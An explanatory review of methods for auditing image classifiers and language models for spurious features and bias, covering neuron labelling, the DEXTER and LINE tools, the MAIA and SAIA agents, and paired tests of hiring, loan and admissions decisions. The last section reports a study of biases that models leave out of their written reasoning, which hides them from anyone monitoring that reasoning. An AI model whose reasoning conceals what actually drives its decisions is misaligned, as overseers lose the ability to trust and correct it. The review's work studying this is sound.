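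The ranking can also be used to repair a model with little retraining. Wang and colleagues retrained only the last layer of five models, using the 100 lowest-ranking training images of each affected class. This reduced the average gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. When they retrained on random images instead, the gap remained. Other researchers have repaired models by keeping only robust neurons, which Rott Shaham and colleagues' agent can select, or by removing unwanted features from language models.

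### Five images, five neurons and a borrowed network

Workers judged each neuron from the five images that activated it most, and the previous section showed how often descriptions of that kind fail on weaker examples. Singla and Feizi checked this by showing workers the most and least active of the 65 images they used per neuron. For 152 of the 160 spurious neurons, most workers thought the heatmaps marked the same thing. Wang and colleagues got a similar result, 95.3%, for the top fifth of each class's images. Neither check covers the other four-fifths, although the ranking includes every image in the class. Some verdicts were also close. Three of five workers thought a neuron for "Alpine ibex" responded to the mountain behind the animal, and two thought it responded to the ibex, so one changed vote would have labelled it core.

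Five neurons may also be too few. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept only the ten neurons with the largest weights for each class in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and accuracy fell from 61% to 29%. When they instead removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 35%. Singla and Feizi ranked neurons by average contribution rather than by weight alone, so their five may account for more of the model's behaviour. Still, a bias spread over twenty small contributions, as in the invented Model B, could easily fall entirely outside the top five.

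Wong and colleagues' solution was to make the list short. They refitted the last layer with a penalty on its weights,

λ[½(1 − α)Σ*w*² + αΣ|*w*|]

whose absolute-value term pushes most weights to exactly zero. About 20 to 30 neurons per class were then enough. A standard ResNet-50 lost less than two points of accuracy, from 74.0% to 72.2%, and its top ten neurons alone reached 69.8%.

People also understood the sparse version better. Annotators saw five of the neurons behind an unnamed class and had to pick which of three images the model would match to that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, compared with 33% for random guessing. In another task, they looked at strongly activating images from two classes, said whether the images shared a pattern, and judged whether the pattern belonged to the objects or the surroundings. They found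 a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer and called a smaller share of the patterns spurious. The smaller share may mean that refitting dropped some spurious neurons, or only that the remaining neurons were easier to recognise as parts of objects.

The researchers tested predictions based on the annotators' judgments. When they edited a chain-link fence into photographs of other things, the sparse model classified the results as "ballplayer". When they added water, it classified them as "snorkel". For over 30% of the sparse model's errors, setting one neuron to zero was enough to correct the answer. Huang and colleagues found no single neurons with such influence in GPT-2 XL.

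However, the edits changed the original model's answer in only some cases. The version with a sparse layer is a different model, so an audit of it may not apply to the model in use. Wong and colleagues measured the difference on a language model that detects toxic comments, which its developers had trained to stop treating words for religious and other groups as signs of toxicity. The neuron labels suggested that the model now treated these words as signs of harmlessness. In a paired test, adding "christianity" to toxic sentences made the sparse version call them non-toxic 74.4% of the time. The original did so 62.2% of the time, so the bias suggested by the labels was real but weaker than in the sparse version.

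The ImageNet studies have a similar problem, because their neurons come from one adversarially trained network and the audit covers others. Wang and colleagues argue that the neurons are still useful because spurious cues come from the training data, which most of the models share. They found that the spurious gaps of different classes were correlated between models, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.69. But all the models were tested on the same twenty images per class. Two badly labelled otter photographs would shift every model's otter gap in the same direction, so some correlation would appear even among models that relied on different features. Wang and colleagues also concede that their method misses patterns to which the adversarially trained network doesn't respond, and that such networks seem to rely more on spurious features than others do. The resulting list may therefore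 omit some spurious features that the audited models use and include some that they don't.

### Automating the labels

Two newer tools replace the photographs and crowd workers with generative models. One of them, *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), searches for a text prompt. A language model fills the gaps in a sentence such as "a picture of a …", an image generator draws the result, and gradients from the classifier adjust the choice of words until the pictures strongly activate a chosen neuron or class. Another model captions the pictures and writes a report on possible biases. The five most important neurons for the class "dog sled" are all spurious, and none of them turned out to respond to a sled.

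DEXTER's main advantage is that it needs no training data. It doesn't save much time, because finding the prompt takes about ten minutes of computing per class, while Wang and colleagues estimate that a person can inspect a class in 30 to 40 seconds.

Carnemolla and colleagues compared DEXTER's prompts with the bare class name on 30 classes from Salient ImageNet. They generated 100 pictures per class and scored how well these activated the class. On the 15 classes with core features, the class name scored 86 and DEXTER's prompt 88. On the 15 with spurious features, the scores were 43 and 63. This larger gap would be expected if a picture of the object alone is often not enough for the classes with spurious features, but scores varied so much between classes that 15 of them can only suggest a difference.

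In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a label for a neuron, an image generator draws five pictures to match it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the label's score. The language model uses the scores so far to propose another label, for ten rounds. The search starts from ImageNet class names, but for a quarter of the neurons in the main tests the winning label was a new one. Pictures of the winning label activated the neuron more than a random photograph did about 95% of the time, compared with 84% for the best older method. Across ordinary photographs, the correlation between a neuron's activation and how well the photograph matched the label averaged only about 0.05, which was the best of the four methods tested but leaves nearly all of the variation in activation unexplained.

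Zaigrajew and colleagues ran both tools on the five most important neurons of six Salient ImageNet classes. The labels for each class follow the same neuron order.

| Class | Human verdict | DEXTER | LINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep | core | tractor, truck, tractor, truck, ford | golfcart, European fire salamander, tractor, pickup, limousine |
| Daisy | core | flower, daisy, daisy, daisy, daisy | sulphur-crested cockatoo, ground beetle, spiny, daisy, tick spider |
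| Rifle | core | pistol, gun, rifle, gun, pistol | revolver, tripod, grand piano, gun accessory, revolver |
| Patio | spurious | porch, chair, window, residence, room | sliding door, oxcart, iPod, golfcart, barber chair |
| Bathing cap | spurious | child, shoulder, look, baby, population | head, swimsuit, macaque, shower cap, graduation attire |
| Seat belt | spurious | leg, face, field, railway, park | scooter mower, eye coverings, car mirror, car mirror, car mirror |

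They see strong agreement on the core classes, but the table supports this only in part. The labels for "pistol" and "revolver" agree well enough, but those for "rifle" and "grand piano" do not. An audit most needs the labels for the spurious classes, and none of those 15 pairs is identical. For "seat belt", an auditor with DEXTER's labels might test outdoor scenery, while one with LINE's would test car mirrors. The classifier could rely on either feature or both, but only testing it would show which.

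LINE's pictures activated the neurons more strongly than DEXTER's on average, though not in every case. Zaigrajew and colleagues think the search missed what the "graduation attire" neuron responds to because none of the starting labels was related to it. They also warn that LINE can find a concept only if the language model can name it and the image generator can depict it, which makes LINE difficult to use on medical images.

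### Signals that nobody suspects

An auditor often does not know which bias to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether common explanation methods help then. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They labelled the model spurious if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the class with the planted signal. For a normal model, the share was below 10% for every signal.

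The explanations were heatmaps of important pixels, rankings of influential training images, and TCAV, a method that measures how far a class score depends on a concept the user defines. Heatmaps highlighted the hospital tag when the researchers supplied images that contained it. On the hand X-rays, the spurious models' heatmaps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal heatmap showing only the tag, where 1 means identical. But the similarity was still 0.46 to 0.61 for normal models, which ignored the tag, so a user could easily conclude that a sound model relied on it. On images without the tag, the heatmaps gave no clear sign that a model was spurious. Neither heatmaps nor TCAV reliably detected reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to test for it.

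Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5. For spurious models, participants who knew nothing about possible signals gave a median of 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with none. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the models. Among participants who knew about the signals in advance, only those using TCAV rejected the models, with a median of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, published the same year (2022), proposes a common measure for all types of explanation and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective for unknown signals.

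Feature labelling avoids part of this problem. Auditors don't have to guess the signal or find images that contain it. They select neurons by their weights, and workers judge whatever they see. If a neuron responds to a hospital tag in the training data, the images that activate it most will show the tag. False alarms also do less damage, because auditors test the model's accuracy after the labelling.

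The workers could still miss a blurred background, because they have to notice a pattern before they can judge it. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals without a location in the image, such as race or gender, but it doesn't always miss them. Wang and colleagues applied the method to hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and found neurons that responded to faces instead of hair. The images that activated these neurons most and least showed people of different skin colours, which suggested a racial bias that the researchers had not seen reported before.

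One success is not enough to calculate a detection rate, and the ImageNet studies have no complete list of spurious features for counting misses. A fair comparison with Adebayo and colleagues' study would need planted signals and annotators who do not know about them. Wang and colleagues found neurons for the background in the waterbird and landbird photographs, but they already knew that this dataset contains a background correlation. Carnemolla and colleagues asked people to rate DEXTER's reports on two classifiers that estimate age, one of them trained on data with too many men in the younger group. The raters knew about the bias beforehand. They gave the reports on the biased classifier about 4.2 out of 5 and those on the balanced one 3.9. They liked both sets of reports, but these ratings do not show whether they could have told the two classifiers apart.

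## Agents that experiment on image models

An agent can choose its own pictures, look at the result and decide what to try next, whereas people who label ImageNet neurons judge a fixed set of pictures. MAIA, the agent that Rott Shaham and colleagues built in 2024, provides the clearest single comparison between describing units and auditing for bias, because the team gave it both tasks with the same tools. A later agent, SAIA, applied the method for testing unit descriptions to whole models.

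### How MAIA runs an experiment

MAIA combines GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can also read images, with a small library of Python functions. One function returns a unit's activation on any image and highlights the region responsible. The agent writes a short program, reads its results, and writes the next one.

MAIA often starts with the 15 ImageNet validation images that activate the unit most, and lists several hypotheses about what they have in common. To test these, it writes prompts for an image generator, Stable Diffusion, or uses an editing model, InstructPix2Pix, to change one thing in a picture. If the top images show bow ties, it can generate one bow tie on a pet and another on a child, or run a small paired test by replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt and checking whether the activation falls. It then revises its hypotheses and keeps testing until it is confident enough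 to write a description and a short label.

GPT-4V might interpret its own test images to fit its hypotheses. MAIA can therefore send the images to a new instance of GPT-4V, which describes them without being given the hypotheses.

### Describing units

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 units in each of three networks: the ImageNet classifier ResNet-152; DINO, which learned from unlabelled images; and the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They compared it with MILAN, a 2022 captioning model that several members of the team had trained on human descriptions of neurons. MILAN describes a unit's top images in one pass, without running experiments. Eight interpretability researchers also labelled a quarter of the units, using MAIA's tools and instructions. They typically needed seven rounds of interaction per unit, and one difficult unit took 39.

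Since nobody knows the right label for a real unit, the team tested how well each label predicted activations. For each label from MAIA, MILAN and the experts, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the unit and seven for neutral pictures, which gave 42 prompts per unit. Another copy of GPT-4 then picked, from all 42, the seven prompts that fitted each label best and the seven that fitted it worst. If a label is good, the unit should activate much more on pictures from the best-fitting prompts than on pictures from the worst-fitting ones.

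In the last block of ResNet-152, the units' average activation was 7.10 on pictures that matched MAIA's labels and 1.74 on neutral ones. The averages were 5.41 and 2.04 for MILAN's labels, and 7.89 and 1.99 for the experts'. The differences nearly vanished in the first two of the network's four residual blocks. In the first block, the averages for MAIA's labels were 0.78 and 0.69, and the experts' matching pictures activated the units less than their neutral ones did. The difference was large in the layer before those blocks (7.28 and 3.53 for MAIA's labels), so being early in the network doesn't alone explain the small differences.

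Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the test mainly ranks labelling methods against each other, because the 42 prompts come from the labels. If all three labels miss what the unit responds to, the test may include no picture of it.

The team built 85 synthetic neurons, programs that imitate units, to compare descriptions against known answers. Each one uses an object detector to search a picture for a concept such as "stripes" and returns the detector's confidence as its activation. Some synthetic neurons respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and others respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Crowd workers saw the true label next to two descriptions and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of trials and to the experts' in 53%. They preferred the experts' description to MILAN's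 in 83%.

The 73% is good evidence that MAIA describes simple visual concepts better than MILAN. The 53% is much weaker evidence about experts, because they had labelled only a quarter of the synthetic neurons, or about 21. If ten judges compared the descriptions of each neuron and judged independently, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points. If the judges always agreed about a neuron, it would be about 11. Either way, 53% is compatible with experts being somewhat better. (The paper reports an interval of a tenth of a point, which is far too narrow to include the variation between neurons.)

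A larger study gives context for MAIA's lead over MILAN. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a label predicts a unit's activation across the entire ImageNet validation set, not just on pictures chosen to fit it. Crowd workers marked which images contained the labelled concept, and the score was the correlation between their marks and the unit's activation. Marking every image would have cost about $600 per label. The researchers therefore sampled the images most likely to affect the correlation, corrected for the uneven sampling, and combined the workers' answers using a method that allowed for a 13% error rate. This cut the cost to 72 cents per label.

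The evaluation covered five methods, tested on 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of two image classifiers. MAIA's labels had an average correlation of 0.12. The best method, Linear Explanations, reached 0.19 even though it could only choose one concept from a fixed list, and CLIP-Dissect, another simple method, reached 0.16. MILAN had already been eliminated after an automated pre-test, in which it scored 0.09 on one network and 0.02 on the other, compared with 0.14 and 0.15 for MAIA. So MAIA beat MILAN again, but MILAN was a weak baseline.

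Oikarinen and colleagues think that MAIA's labels are too specific because the agent concentrates on the highest activations. Its instructions encourage this. The agent has to find the concepts that "maximally activate" the unit and revise its hypotheses only when a new image produces a higher activation than before, and the instructions give "dogs running on the grass" as a better answer than "dog". An agent that followed them perfectly would still describe only what activates the unit most strongly. MAIA was also expensive. Labeling 100 neurons cost $65 in one network and $116 in the other, including repeat runs for neurons on which it had returned no description. Zaigrajew and colleagues designed LINE partly as a simpler alternative.

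### Removing neurons that follow the background

MAIA's second task started from a known bias in Spawrious, a dataset of generated pictures of four dog breeds. In the training images, each breed usually appears against a particular background, and in the test images the pairings change. A network that has learned to recognize snow instead of bulldogs will therefore do badly on the test.

Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a small classifier, ResNet-18, on the biased images. Its last layer has 512 neurons. They chose 50 of these by refitting the layer with an absolute-value penalty like the one Wong and colleagues used. MAIA then experimented on each of the 50 and labelled it "selective" if it responded to exactly one breed in all surroundings, and "spurious" otherwise. It labelled 22 neurons selective, and the researchers fitted a new last layer to those, still using biased images.

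| Neurons in the last layer | Images used to choose and fit them | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512, original model | biased | 0.731 |
| 50 chosen by the penalty | biased | 0.779 |
| 22 chosen at random from the 50 | biased | 0.705 |
| 22 chosen by the penalty | biased | 0.757 |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | biased | 0.837 |
| 147 chosen by the penalty | balanced | 0.830 |
| 22 chosen by the penalty | balanced | 0.865 |

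MAIA's choice improved the original model by more than ten points without a balanced dataset, meaning one in which breed and background are unrelated. With such a dataset, the penalty alone did better, at 0.865. MAIA is therefore most useful when no balanced dataset is available, as is usually the case when nobody has noticed the bias.

The comparison between 0.837 and 0.757 isn't quite fair, because the team refitted MAIA's 22 neurons without a penalty but kept the penalised weights for the other 22. A penalty strong enough to remove most neurons also shrinks the weights of those that remain. The random sets are a better control because the team refitted them in the same way as MAIA's. They averaged 0.705, give or take 0.05, so MAIA's choice of neurons clearly mattered.

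It is less clear that MAIA succeeded by recognising backgrounds. Under its instructions, a neuron that responded to two breeds also counted as spurious, even if it ignored the background. MAIA may have discarded some neurons for that reason, and the accuracy figures cannot show how many. The researchers did not tell MAIA which breed went with which background, but they listed the breeds and the five kinds of background and advised it to answer "spurious" when in doubt. Its test pictures were also unusually suitable because they came from a slightly newer version of the image generator that produced Spawrious. An audit of a model trained on photographs would have none of these advantages.

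Still, questions about single neurons improved the behaviour of a whole model here. MAIA only had to decide whether each neuron tracked one breed, not describe the neuron accurately. The neurons were also in the last layer, where each one contributes directly to the class scores.

### Probing a class output for bias

Rott Shaham and colleagues set up the bias task in almost the same way as the task of describing units. They treated the output of ResNet-152 for one class, such as "flagpole", as if it were another neuron, and asked MAIA to find settings in which that output was low even though the object was present, or high for only part of the class. The instructions for both tasks begin with the same sentence.

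A description of an internal unit doesn't establish whether the unit affects the model's behaviour. When the unit is the output itself, such as the "flagpole" score, a correct description of what raises it also describes the model's behaviour. However, that description doesn't measure bias. A few generated images can show that a setting lowers the score, but Δ also depends on how often that setting occurs among the images the model will receive, and MAIA had no such population to sample from.

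The results are a set of examples in which MAIA reported preferences for some classes and uniform behaviour for others, including "flagpole". Rott Shaham and colleagues call this a preliminary demonstration. They had no list of true biases to compare the answers with, and they did not count how many of the reported biases also appeared in new images. A lower class score is not necessarily a mistake, since the classifier may still pick the right class.

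The evidence from the three tasks differs greatly in strength. On Spawrious, the team measured the repaired network's accuracy on images with known answers, and the bias that MAIA was supposed to remove was known to exist. The synthetic neurons also have known answers, but they are simple programs, so MAIA may describe them well but still fail on a unit in a real network that responds to a mix of things. The bias task has no score, so nobody knows how often MAIA would miss a bias or report one that isn't there. Its success on Spawrious doesn't show how well it finds biases, because the researchers had already given it the rule for sorting neurons.

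MAIA makes mistakes, several of which would matter more in an audit than in labelling. In one run it generated an underwater picture that activated a unit more strongly than any of the ImageNet examples. It then wrote an overly specific label based on that image, without testing anything else. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias and also warn about conclusions from small samples. Faulty pictures can also mislead MAIA. InstructPix2Pix struggles with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase, and Stable Diffusion sometimes gives an attribute to the wrong object. If the editor fails to remove a person from a picture and the score stays the same, MAIA may conclude that people don't affect the score. The team told MAIA to phrase edits as replacements, because instructions to remove something often failed. Using a newer image generator, DALL-E 3, also improved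 the unit labels.

The researchers say that a person should supervise the agent and that its failure to find a bias is not evidence that the model has none.

### An agent that checks its own conclusion

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the task for which MAIA had no score. Its agent, SAIA, receives a model and a concept such as "teddy bear" and must find which attributes of a picture the model relies on to recognise that concept. SAIA runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has much the same tools as MAIA, but it reads only the model's output score.

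SAIA starts as MAIA does, by looking at top-scoring images, forming hypotheses, and testing them on generated and edited pictures. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate language model reads it and writes 20 prompts to test it. Ten describe the object with the attribute, and the other ten leave the attribute out. An image generator draws the pictures and the model being audited scores them. If the conclusion is right, the first ten should score high and the other ten low. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, SAIA receives the pictures and scores and starts another round of experiments. In one run, SAIA had concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. In the check, the highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear, so SAIA changed its hypothesis.

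The limit is ten rounds, but most runs stop after two to four. A full run of ten costs about $3.

The check uses different pictures in its two groups, and everything except the attribute can vary within each group, so it is not a paired test. A classroom picture may also contain children, a whiteboard and brighter light, and the model could be responding to any of these. The check alone cannot separate them, but SAIA can by editing pictures during its experiments.

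### 130 models with a known reliance

To find out how often SAIA is right, Li and colleagues built 130 models with 18 kinds of reliance on purpose. Each combines two existing networks. One detects the object and returns a score *O*(*x*), and the other checks whether the attribute is present. The combined model returns

*s*(*x*) = *O*(*x*) if the attribute is present

*s*(*x*) = (1 − α) *O*(*x*) if it is absent

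where α sets the strength of the reliance. (The paper calls α a multiplication factor, but also says that higher values mean stronger reliance, which fits this formula.) If the object itself is missing, the model returns a low random score. One model recognises buses best when they are red, another prefers birds on a beach, and others react to the age or gender of the person using an object. A further group reverses familiar associations, for example with an apron detector that prefers men.

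Each of these model organisms has a bias controlled by a single if-then rule that a short English sentence can state completely. This makes it possible to mark SAIA's answer as right or wrong, but it also makes the problem easier than in a trained network, whose score may depend on dozens of cues to different degrees.

The main measure is the predictiveness score. The researchers again use a description to generate ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. They then split the model's actual scores into high and low at a threshold and calculate the fraction of predictions that were right. If nine of the ten "high" pictures and eight of the ten "low" ones score as predicted, the predictiveness score is 17/20, or 0.85. A useless description should get about 0.5.

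SAIA's predictiveness rose over the rounds and came close to that of the true descriptions. Its final score was higher than those of three alternatives: a MILAN-style method that only looks at top images, a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model as SAIA but no check, and the best of ten independent runs of that agent. Scores were lower when the reliance was weaker and on the reversed age and gender models. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's associations are responsible. If it associates aprons with women, the agent may be slow to test the opposite.

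This result is somewhat circular, because SAIA keeps working until it passes a check that closely resembles the final test. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. If a useless description predicted each picture correctly half the time, it would have about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right on one attempt, and about a 19% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. But the best-of-ten baseline has the same advantage, and SAIA still did better.

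The predictiveness score also ignores the size of an effect. Suppose one model gives 0.35 to every picture with the attribute and 0.32 to every picture without it, while another gives 0.90 and 0.10. With a threshold between each model's two values, the description gets a perfect score for both models. An auditor would also want to know that the difference is 0.03 in the first model and 0.80 in the second.

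A second test avoids the circularity. GPT-4 saw the true description of a model and chose which of two candidates was closer to it. For models with a strong reliance, it preferred SAIA's description to those of the three alternatives in 59% to 62% of comparisons, a modest advantage. If SAIA were clearly better on a share *d* of the models and GPT-4 chose at random on the rest, SAIA's preference rate would be *d* + (1 − *d*)/2, so a rate of 60% would mean that SAIA was clearly better on one model in five.

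SAIA beat the MILAN-style method and the MAIA-style agent by about the same margin, which suggests that choosing experiments without checking the conclusion added little here. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found something similar in language models. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, described the components of circuits, which are groups of components that carry out one task together. It averaged 14 tool calls per component, but its descriptions matched published ones no more consistently than those the same model wrote in one pass from a fixed set of results.

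The published descriptions used in that comparison are not always reliable. One component known as a "previous-token head" gave most of its attention to the previous token in only 42% of 150 texts. Claude had also memorised at least one of the circuits and could list its parts without running any experiments. Its descriptions got worse when Haklay and colleagues heavily scrambled the experimental results, so it was not relying on memory alone. But when the agent may already know the answers, an evaluation could easily hide the benefit of good experiments. The synthetic neurons and the 130 models are useful partly because the researchers built a known answer into each one.

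### Two attributes joined by "and" or "or"

Real models often rely on several cues at once, so Li and colleagues built ten more models with two attributes each. Five required both attributes, as in a bench detector that gives full scores only to wooden benches on a beach. The other five required at least one, as in a bench detector that gives full scores to any wooden bench and any bench on a beach.

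| Rule | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed ("and") | MAIA-style | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Both needed ("and") | SAIA | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Either enough ("or") | MAIA-style | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Either enough ("or") | SAIA | 60% | 20% | 20% |

There were five models per rule, so 80% means four models and 20% means one. The difference of four to none on the "and" models is unlikely to be luck, but the difference of one to none on the "or" models could easily be luck.

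The self-check explains much of SAIA's success with conditions joined by "and". Suppose that the full condition is "wooden and on a beach", that the agent has found only "wooden", and that one bench picture in ten happens to show a beach. Nine of the ten wooden benches in the "high" group then score low. All ten pictures in the "low" group score low as predicted, so the description is right for only 11 of the 20 pictures, and the agent has to keep looking.

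When the two conditions are joined by "or", the same half-right answer passes easily. All ten wooden benches score high, as the description predicts. Of the ten that are not wooden, only the one on a beach also scores high, so the description is right about 19 of the 20 and the agent stops. Li and colleagues also suspect that SAIA tends to stop once it has found one attribute.

That can account for only one of SAIA's four failures on the "or" models, because in the other three it found neither attribute. Changing one attribute at a time probably misleads it as well. In an image of a wooden bench on a beach, changing the wood to metal leaves the score high because of the beach, and changing the beach to a park instead leaves it high because of the wood. Each edit makes the changed attribute look irrelevant, and the score drops only when both are changed together. Redundant units cause the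 same difficulty in ablation tests. For this bench detector, SAIA settled on "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", presumably because such benches are often wooden.

This weakness matters for audits because a bias could plausibly follow an "or" rule. If either a first name or a college name could trigger a hiring model's bias, an auditor who changed one at a time could conclude that the model used neither. Li and colleagues suggest using a tree-shaped search to find further attributes after the first.

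### What SAIA found in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models without planted biases, CLIP and a version of the object detector YOLOv8 for autonomous driving. For CLIP, the score was the similarity between a picture and a caption such as "A picture of a scientist". SAIA concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms and scientists by traditional laboratories. It also found that YOLOv8 detects pedestrians better near crosswalks, and cyclists better from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

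Generated pictures might exaggerate such effects, so the team repeated the comparison on real photographs with and without the attribute.

| Model and object | Attribute | Generated pictures, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | rear or 45-degree view | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
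| YOLOv8, pedestrian | crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All the differences point in the predicted direction, but their sizes change a lot. CLIP's difference shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02 for teachers and from 0.06 to 0.01 for a fifth concept, wine glasses. YOLOv8's differences become much larger. The averages come without error margins, so it is hard to tell how meaningful a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 is.

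The pedestrian result would be the most worrying for safety, because failing to detect people who cross in unexpected places is especially dangerous. But these photographs are not paired either, so people on a crosswalk may be closer to the camera, or less hidden behind parked cars, than people elsewhere. Such differences could account for part of the drop from 0.49 to 0.07, and editing the crosswalk out of the same photographs would show how much. It is also unclear which correlations in the CLIP results should count as spurious. A classroom is reasonable evidence that a picture shows a teacher, and it becomes a problem only if somebody uses the score to decide who is a teacher. Li and colleagues leave it to the model's users to judge what is spurious.

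SAIA depends on its image generator as much as MAIA does. When the researchers replaced half of its prompts with blank ones, the agent noticed the unrelated pictures and adapted in 80% of the affected trials. In another test, SAIA examined a tie detector that relied on the presence of a man, and the researchers varied how often the generator drew men. The agent always found the right answer, but it needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men, because nearly every tie then got a high score and SAIA had little contrast to learn from.

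### Reusing the test without the unit labels

Li and colleagues adopted the method used to check descriptions of internal units, though none of SAIA's findings relied on such a description. The method is to turn a description into pictures that should score high and pictures that should score low, then measure whether they do. It works for both tasks because it needs only a claim in words and a system that returns a number for each picture. The number can be a neuron's activation or a model's confidence that it sees a pedestrian.

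*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies the same kind of test to biological neurons in the visual system of monkeys. A language model writes 15 prompts from a hypothesis about what excites a neuron, and the researchers test whether the resulting pictures change the neuron's activity as predicted. They also shift, resize and rotate the pictures, because some of these neurons respond only to edges at a particular angle, which the image generator can't produce on request.

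The labels themselves are harder to reuse in an audit, because an accurate label doesn't show whether the model should rely on that unit. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, reduce a classifier to a few dozen SAE features, few enough to name individually with an agent like MAIA. They still want a person to review the names, since the classifier may rely on a well-named feature for the wrong reason. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates part of that review. It compares the strength of the link between a concept and a class inside an image model with how often the two are active together on pictures of that class. In a model trained on ImageNet, this comparison revealed spurious links for "freight car" and "hummingbird" without human annotation.

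## Testing hiring, loan and admissions decisions without looking inside

SAIA's conclusions were checked on two groups of generated pictures, which could differ in more than the attribute being tested. Matched pairs are easier to make with written applications, because an auditor can add one sentence and leave the rest unchanged. Choosing what to test is harder, because a model might respond to countless details of an application. Arcuschin and colleagues measured how religious affiliation affected Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. They had another language model choose what to test, and they automated the rest of the audit too.

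Arcuschin and colleagues looked for biases that language models leave out of their written reasoning, or chain of thought, since a person who monitored only the reasoning would miss them. They tested seven models from 2025 on 1,336 résumés for one job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. Each model wrote out its reasoning before answering yes or no.

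### From 30 applications to a list of attributes

The audit sorts the applications for a task into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30, without seeing any decisions by the models under test, and lists attributes that might sway a biased evaluator. For each attribute, it also writes two editing instructions, one to strengthen it and one to weaken or remove it. An edit for gender might change "Neil" to "Neila" or swap the pronouns after the name.

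A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, follows the instructions to write two versions of each application. GPT-5.2 then rates up to 100 pairs per attribute, and the attribute stays in the audit only if at least three-quarters of those pairs differ in little besides that attribute.

Next, the model under test answers a sample of the original applications. The audit drops any attribute that the model's reasoning cites as a reason in more than 30% of them. (Merely repeating a fact from the application doesn't count.) The model then receives the paired versions in rounds, starting with 200 applications and roughly doubling the number each time. After each round, the audit drops attributes that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped, as well as those with almost no chance of reaching statistical significance. It also stops early when the evidence for an effect is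 already strong. These stopping rules saved about a third of the cost, which came to roughly $5,000 for all seven models and three tasks.

### Counting the flips

Suppose that, out of *N* pairs, the model accepts *b* applications only when the attribute is present and *c* only when it is absent. The effect size Δ, which is the difference between the two acceptance rates, is then

Δ = (*b* − *c*)/*N*

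The models' answers vary at random, so a few decisions would flip even between two identical copies of an application. But if the attribute has no effect, a flip is equally likely in either direction, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how surprising the imbalance would then be:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*)

The formula leaves out pairs with the same decision on both versions. It is unreliable when fewer than 20 decisions flip, so *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which uses the test to compare text classifiers, switches to an exact calculation for small counts. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* gives the exact version, which adds up coin-toss probabilities.

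Say that 200 pairs produce 15 flips, 12 towards acceptance and 3 away from it. Δ is 9/200, or 4.5 percentage points. The chance that 15 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly is

2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455)/2¹⁵ = 0.035

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one, two or three heads. An auditor who had tested only this attribute could report a bias at the usual threshold of 0.05.

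If an auditor tests 80 attributes, about four will pass the 0.05 threshold by luck even if none has any effect. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of attributes tested. Here that gives 0.05/80, or about 0.0006, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole audit at or below 5%. The split of 12 to 3 does not come close to meeting this stricter threshold. Ten times as many flips in the same proportion, 120 to 30, would give χ² = 54 and a *p*-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions came close to that split when the application stated the applicant's ethnicity. The published effect of 6.0 points over 1,490 pairs, with *p* = 2.7 × 10⁻¹³, implies roughly 150 flips, about 120 of them in favour of the minority applicant.

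The correction makes the test more likely to miss small biases. With 1,600 pairs, a significance threshold of 0.001 and a fifth of decisions flipping, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 4.6 percentage points.

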